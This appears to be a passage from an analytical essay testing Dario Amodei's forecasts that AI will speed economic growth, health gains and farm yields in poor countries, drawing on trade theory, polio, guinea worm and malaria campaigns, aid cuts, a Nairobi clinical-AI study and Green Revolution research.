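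If Amodei is instead right about both groups, and income per person grows by 20% a year in sub-Saharan Africa and by 10 to 15% in the United States, today's 37-fold gap would still be 16- to 25-fold after 10 years. Under Latham-Proença's central assumptions, the gap would widen to about 50-fold. Even that estimate is based on income per person growing by 2.5% a year in sub-Saharan Africa, where it shrank by 0.3% a year from 2016 to 2024.

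### Wages and AI rents

Trade theory gives more reason for hope about wages. In the Heckscher–Ohlin model, countries export goods that make heavy use of the resources they have in abundance, and trade pushes wages for equally skilled workers towards the same level everywhere. Rich countries are then richer because more of their workers are skilled. If AI can do skilled work cheaply, skill becomes abundant and its wage premium falls, while the less skilled work that complements it becomes more valuable, so the wage gap between rich and poor countries shrinks.

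Much of the money that skilled workers lose could become AI rents, the income that goes to the owners of AI models, chips and data centres. These owners are mostly in rich countries, so the income gap between rich and poor countries could widen even as wages converge. Suppose that four-fifths of people live in poor countries and that AI rents come to make up nearly all income. If people in rich countries start out twice as rich, poor countries must own two-thirds of the rents to keep the gap from growing. If they start out five times as rich, poor countries must own 44%.

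AI rents may never become that large. If competition drove the price of AI down to its cost, most of the gains would go to users, including those in poor countries. Amodei told Patel that he expects three or four main AI companies, with profit margins that are neither astronomical nor zero.

The wage result is also fragile, because real wages for the same work differ enormously between countries and the model assumes that AI does not automate physical work. Cristian Alonso and colleagues, in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), modelled robots that substitute closely for labour in general. They found that better robots make countries diverge, because advanced economies gain more from them.

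### Growing without cheap labour

Most countries that escaped poverty since the Second World War did it by exporting goods made with cheap labour. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), warn that AI could reverse these gains because it reduces the need for both labour and natural resources, the main things poor countries sell. Amodei acknowledges that automation poses challenges for countries that have not yet industrialised, and leaves economists and policymakers to find an answer.

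This is a serious gap because it affects both halves of the 20%. East Asian planners used export promotion to raise growth. If robot factories can undercut low-wage ones, the technology behind the second 10 points would remove one of the best-tested ways of getting the first 10, and AI finance ministers would need a new strategy.

Exporting services looks no safer. Many African governments have bet on outsourced office work and IT, which pay two to four times as much as manufacturing, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*. Tadepalli thinks AI has made this strategy unworkable, and that few countries could have copied India's success with it anyway. He also doubts that domestic services such as transport and retail could replace exported ones, since they need manufactured goods to carry and sell.

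In his follow-up, Latham-Proença proposes that poor countries acquire AI-enhanced machines. He expects exporting to become harder and capital to flow to the booming rich economies, so he argues that governments should find and remove whatever stops their firms from investing in such machines. Tadepalli considers this the most optimistic strategy. A country can import self-driving tractors or warehouse robots quickly, whereas schooling takes decades to show results. He compares the strategy to that of East Asian governments, which held down the interest that savers earned so that firms could borrow cheaply.

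AI may make it harder for poor countries to pay for the machines. Tadepalli expects AI investment to push up interest rates around the world, which could force heavily indebted governments to default. Many already have little to spend, as Grigorian (2026) notes in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*. And if machines rather than workers produce the growth, most people will share in it only if governments redistribute the income. Tadepalli is fairly confident that the United States would do so, but much less confident that poor countries would.

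Patel told Amodei that catch-up growth has worked by bringing foreign capital and know-how to underused labour, and asked what happens when labour is no longer what the economy lacks. Amodei answered that philanthropy should play some role but growth generated within a country is better. He suggested building data centres in Africa and making sure some of the new AI-driven biotech companies start in the developing world, with local people supervising the AI.

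These suggestions might help some countries, but they are small next to the problem. Data centres employ few people and need reliable electricity, which many African countries lack. If foreigners own a data centre, the host country earns rent, taxes and payments for power, but most of the income from the chips and models goes abroad. Biotech companies need experienced scientists, who are scarce in the poorest countries. Amodei said in the same interview that growth will come easily with powerful AI and that distributing the benefits will be the hard part. Rich countries could send some of their gains to poor ones, but The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that large, sustained transfers of this kind have little precedent.

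## Getting medicines and food to the poorest countries

Amodei forecasts that perhaps half of AI-driven health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He suggests a goal of making the developing world substantially healthier by then than rich countries are today.

The goal is much more ambitious than the forecast. Life expectancy is about 62 years in sub-Saharan Africa and about 80 in high-income countries, and much of the gap comes from diseases that doctors can already prevent or treat. Closing it would mean delivering existing treatments as well as new ones. Rwanda, where life expectancy has risen faster than in almost any other country, took about two decades to gain 19 years.

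The forecast is also ambiguous, because a treatment can arrive in a country without reaching most of the people who need it. COVID-19 vaccines arrived in nearly every country within about a year of their approval, but three years later, only about a third of people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Someone also has to invent the treatments that poor countries need. Rethink Priorities estimates that neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. It expects AI drug discovery to favour profitable diseases unless governments or donors change the incentives. Powerful AI would make research far cheaper, which weakens this objection, but someone would still have to pay for clinical trials.

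### Eradication campaigns

Amodei's main evidence on delivery is that top-down campaigns have wiped out smallpox and nearly wiped out polio and guinea worm. He thinks AI could improve the epidemiological models and logistics behind such campaigns.

Smallpox was an unusually easy target. According to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*, the virus infected only humans and never lay dormant in the body. Health workers could recognise patients easily and vaccinate their contacts. One dose gave lasting protection and left a visible mark, so even untrained staff could check that it had worked. Even so, D. A. Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, says in the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that success "hung in the balance on many occasions", and recalls wars, floods, refugees and obstructive bureaucracies.

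Polio is harder to eradicate. Most infected people never fall ill, so the virus spreads unnoticed. It has three types, and immunity to one does not protect against the others. Children also need several doses of a vaccine that works better in some children than in others. The eradication campaign began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000. It has since missed about a dozen deadlines, according to *A Risk Management Approach to Global Pandemics of Infectious Disease*, and the current one is 2027.

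Wild poliovirus caused 12 cases in 2023, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, according to a Rotary club post (Harris, 2026). Afghanistan had 42 cases by late October 2026 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026), and Pakistan reported its 11th on 30 November (Khan, *11th polio case of 2026 reported from K-P's Khyber district*, 2026). Together the two countries had at least 53 cases in 2026, more than in all of 2025. Amodei's figure of fewer than 100 cases a year is still correct for wild polio, but the number has stopped falling.

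His figure also leaves out cases caused by the vaccine. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can regain the ability to paralyse if it circulates for long enough among unvaccinated children. These vaccine-derived strains caused 524 cases in 2023. Health Policy Watch's *Wild poliovirus transmission persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* reports 151 cases of the most common vaccine-derived type in 13 countries by late October 2025.

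Guinea worm has come closer to eradication, even though no vaccine or medicine exists for it. People catch it from contaminated water, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin. Human cases fell from 3.5 million a year in 1986 to 10 in 2025, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026). Hundreds of thousands of trained village volunteers did much of the eradication work, some of them in very weak states. This supports Amodei's optimism better than smallpox does.

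The last cases of Guinea worm persist largely because the worm also infects animals, mainly dogs. Countries reported 683 animal infections in 2025, 445 of them in Cameroon. Fighting in Mali, South Sudan and Sudan also keeps health workers away from some communities, according to *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*.

Better models would probably not remove these obstacles. National guinea worm programmes investigated more than a million reports of possible cases in 2025, nearly all within 24 hours, so they do not seem short of information. Afghan officials blame this year's rise in polio on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. AI might predict where those families will settle, but vaccinators would still need permission to go from door to door. New vaccines and drugs look more useful. A one-dose polio vaccine and a drug that cleared guinea worm from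 dogs would make the two campaigns much easier.

### Malaria vaccines

Malaria killed an estimated 579,000 people in Africa in 2024, about three-quarters of them children under five. The first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, was slow to reach children there. European regulators endorsed it in 2015, but the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted pilot programmes first and recommended wider use only in 2021. Cameroon became the first country to add it to routine immunisation in January 2024. If a new vaccine took as long to get from endorsement to routine use, AI would have to design and test it within about a year for it to reach the first country within Amodei's decade. A second vaccine, R21, entered routine use faster, nine months after WHO recommended it.

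The vaccines work, though not perfectly. In the pilot areas of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, RTS,S cut deaths among eligible children by 13%, according to ABC News' *The new malaria vaccine helps in Africa but faces dosing test* (2026). In separate trials, both vaccines prevented more than half of malaria cases in the first year after three doses. Countries have received over 52 million doses.

Many children miss the fourth dose, which prolongs protection and is due around age two. In the pilots, about 80% of children got the first dose and 46% got the fourth. In Cameroon, the 2025 figures were 68% and 25%.

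These numbers support Amodei's argument for a vaccine that people need only once. If as many children had received such a vaccine as received the first dose in the pilots, about 80% would have been fully protected instead of 46%. No such vaccine exists yet, but he notes that researchers are working on one.

### Altering mosquitoes

Some of Amodei's ideas would not require treating people, such as releasing mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that stops them from spreading disease. The bacterium, *Wolbachia*, makes it harder for the dengue virus to multiply inside a mosquito. Females pass it to their young, and males that carry it cannot produce offspring with females that lack it, so carriers tend to replace the rest over several generations.

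*Efficacy of Wolbachia-Infected Mosquito Deployments for the Control of Dengue* (2021), by Adi Utarini and colleagues, reports a test of this in Yogyakarta, Indonesia. The researchers divided part of the city into 24 areas and released the mosquitoes in 12 chosen at random. Among patients who came to clinics with a fever, 2.3% of those from treated areas had dengue, compared with 9.4% from untreated areas. The researchers estimated the protection at 77% (95% confidence interval 65% to 85%).

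This excellent result was for dengue, and *Wolbachia* is much harder to establish in the *Anopheles* mosquitoes that carry malaria. The releases also took months of repeated work in each area, more than the "one or a few centralized actions" that Amodei has in mind.

A gene drive comes closer to that description. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all offspring inherit it, and it can spread even if it harms the species. Kyros Kyrou and colleagues (2018) built a drive that makes female *Anopheles* mosquitoes sterile if they inherit two copies. It wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations.

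Politics has held this work back in Burkina Faso. In August 2025 the research consortium Target Malaria took an early step there by releasing genetically modified male mosquitoes that did not carry a gene drive. Within two weeks the military government suspended the project and ordered the researchers to destroy their samples.

Burkina Faso has made progress against malaria by other means. Its reported malaria deaths fell from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, and cases fell by 32%, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026).

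### Aid cuts

Rich countries have cut health aid sharply since the essay appeared. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that this aid fell by about 21% in 2025, to $39 billion, mostly because of US cuts. The Global Fund's *Results Report 2026* (2026) describes the cuts as "abrupt and far-reaching". Malaria was already getting worse when they came. The world had 282 million cases in 2024, nine million more than in 2023, according to allAfrica (2026).

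A 30% cut in malaria funding could cause 146 million extra cases and 397,000 deaths in Africa by 2030, according to a projection in *Africa Could See 146 Million More Malaria Cases if Funding Falls 30%* (Diarra, 2026). Meanwhile, the charity evaluator GiveWell will put up to $214 million into the malaria vaccine programme of Gavi, the international vaccine alliance (Gavi, 2026). Gavi also expects a price cut of about 40% for the RTS,S vaccine to save $50 million between 2027 and 2029.

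Amodei was an early donor to GiveWell and learned from it that some health charities achieve far more than others. He hopes AI would find even better ways to spend. After a 21% cut in funding, donors need to get about 27% more health from each remaining dollar just to achieve as much as before. That seems possible, given how much charities differ in effectiveness.

### AI in clinics

AI can also help health workers directly. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a yellow or red alert if it finds a possible mistake. The clinician decides what to do. Robert Korom and colleagues, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't.

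Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Of the patients these clinicians saw, 3.8% later reported that they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI helped to run the study, and the health non-profit PATH later set up a randomised trial to measure patients' outcomes.

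Penda had to coach its staff before they acted on most of the serious alerts. It already had clinicians, computers and medicines, which many rural clinics lack. The results are encouraging for working clinics, especially since the study used GPT-4o, a far weaker model than those of late 2026, but they provide little evidence about places that have no working clinic.

### Whether people would refuse

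Amodei worries about what he calls the "opt-out problem". People who turn down AI's benefits might fall further behind, and those least able to make good decisions might reject the technology that would help them decide better. He does not think it ethical to force anyone to accept it, but he is reassured that most people in the past have adopted new technology when the choice was theirs. The technologies that opponents have succeeded in holding back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective decisions.

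Evidence from the malaria vaccine pilots supports Amodei. Researchers found that parents overwhelmingly accepted the vaccine, and that children missed later doses mainly because of transport costs, poor follow-up, a lack of reminders, and parents' work or childcare. AI could at least help with the reminders.

Polio shows how much damage a temporary refusal can do. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria stopped vaccinating after religious leaders claimed that the vaccine caused infertility. The boycott in Kano lasted about 11 months, and the virus spread from Nigeria to around 20 countries. People eventually accepted the vaccine, as Amodei would predict, but WHO didn't certify Africa free of wild polio until 2020, 17 years after the boycott began and longer than the whole period his forecast covers.

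Amodei's distinction between individual and collective choices also counts against the shortcuts he favours most. The great advantage of a gene drive is that it doesn't need individual patients to cooperate, but that also means nobody can opt out. Governments therefore have to decide whether to use one, and a single government can stop it, as Burkina Faso's did.

### Whether better health would raise incomes

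Amodei expects that ending AIDS, malaria and parasitic worms would have a "transformative effect on productivity". Some evidence on individuals supports this. Joan Hamory and colleagues (2021) found that Kenyan children who received two to three extra years of treatment in a school deworming programme earned 13% more per hour 20 years later. But the gain came in adulthood, so a similar programme would add little to growth within 5 to 10 years.

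Evidence on whole countries is less favourable. In *Disease and Development* (2007), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson studied the spread of penicillin, DDT and other new ways of fighting disease from the 1940s. These helped some countries much more than others, depending on which diseases they had. Where life expectancy rose most, more people had to share the same land and capital. Population grew faster than total output, so income per person did not rise.

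David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink dispute this in *Disease and Development Revisited* (2014). The countries that gained most in life expectancy had started out least healthy, and their poor initial health may have slowed their later growth. When Bloom and his co-authors allowed for initial health, the negative effect disappeared. Acemoglu and Johnson replied that their result holds under reasonable ways of correcting for this. The dispute is about whether the effect was positive at all, and neither answer implies growth anywhere near 10% a year.

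Quamrul Ashraf, Ashley Lester and David Weil simulated the effect of better health on income per person in *When Does Improving Health Raise GDP?* (2008). Their model accounts for healthier workers, more schooling and population growth. Compared with no improvement, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 lowered income per person for roughly the first 30 years but eventually raised it by about 15%. Eradicating malaria added only about 2% in the long run. They concluded that the case for better health should be humanitarian rather than economic.

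AIDS may be different, because it mostly kills adults of working age. Amodei also mentions treatments that would improve mood and focus. These could make today's workers more productive straight away, but he does not estimate by how much.

### A second Green Revolution

The first Green Revolution began in the 1960s, when plant breeders developed short, sturdy varieties of wheat and rice that could carry heavy grain without falling over. Farmers who also had fertiliser and irrigation got much larger harvests. Amodei hopes AI could bring a second one through better crops, including genetically engineered ones, and more efficient supply chains.

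In *Two Blades of Grass* (2021), Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender estimate that the new varieties raised yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010. They also estimate that GDP per person in 2010 would have been 17% lower if the Green Revolution had come ten years later. If a decade of the Green Revolution was worth about that much, it added a little under two percentage points a year to growth. This is a large effect for a single group of technologies, and larger than any estimated in the health studies.

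Africa gained less from the Green Revolution than Asia and Latin America did. Breeders concentrated on wheat and rice, while many Africans live on cassava, sorghum, millet and yams. Varieties from Asia and Latin America often did badly in African conditions, which also vary widely from place to place. Few African farmers had irrigation, and bad roads made fertiliser expensive.

AI could help with the first of these problems. Tadepalli, who once considered starting a company to do this, says that agricultural research is concentrated in the United States and on American crops. Research on poor countries' crops usually costs too much to be worthwhile, but cheaper breeding and testing could change that. This is one of the better arguments for Amodei's view, because it explains why AI might succeed where the first Green Revolution fell short. But breeders would still have to test plants over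 several seasons, and poor countries would still need better roads. Governments may also object to the crops. Kenya banned imports of genetically modified food from 2012 to 2022.

Weather forecasts can reach farmers much sooner. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts used AI models from Google and the European weather centre, and correctly predicted that the rains would stall partway across the country.

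Fiona Burlig and colleagues had already tested the value of such forecasts in a randomised trial in 250 Indian villages, described in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024). Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted less land. Those who got good news spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs. So farmers do act on forecasts, although Rethink Priorities warns that distrust and fear of risk have often kept them from following other advice.

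Farming makes up about 17% of sub-Saharan Africa's output. If AI helped the region's farmers double their production in ten years, far faster than in the first Green Revolution, this would directly add about 1.6 percentage points a year to growth. The gain could be larger if workers no longer needed on farms found more productive jobs elsewhere.
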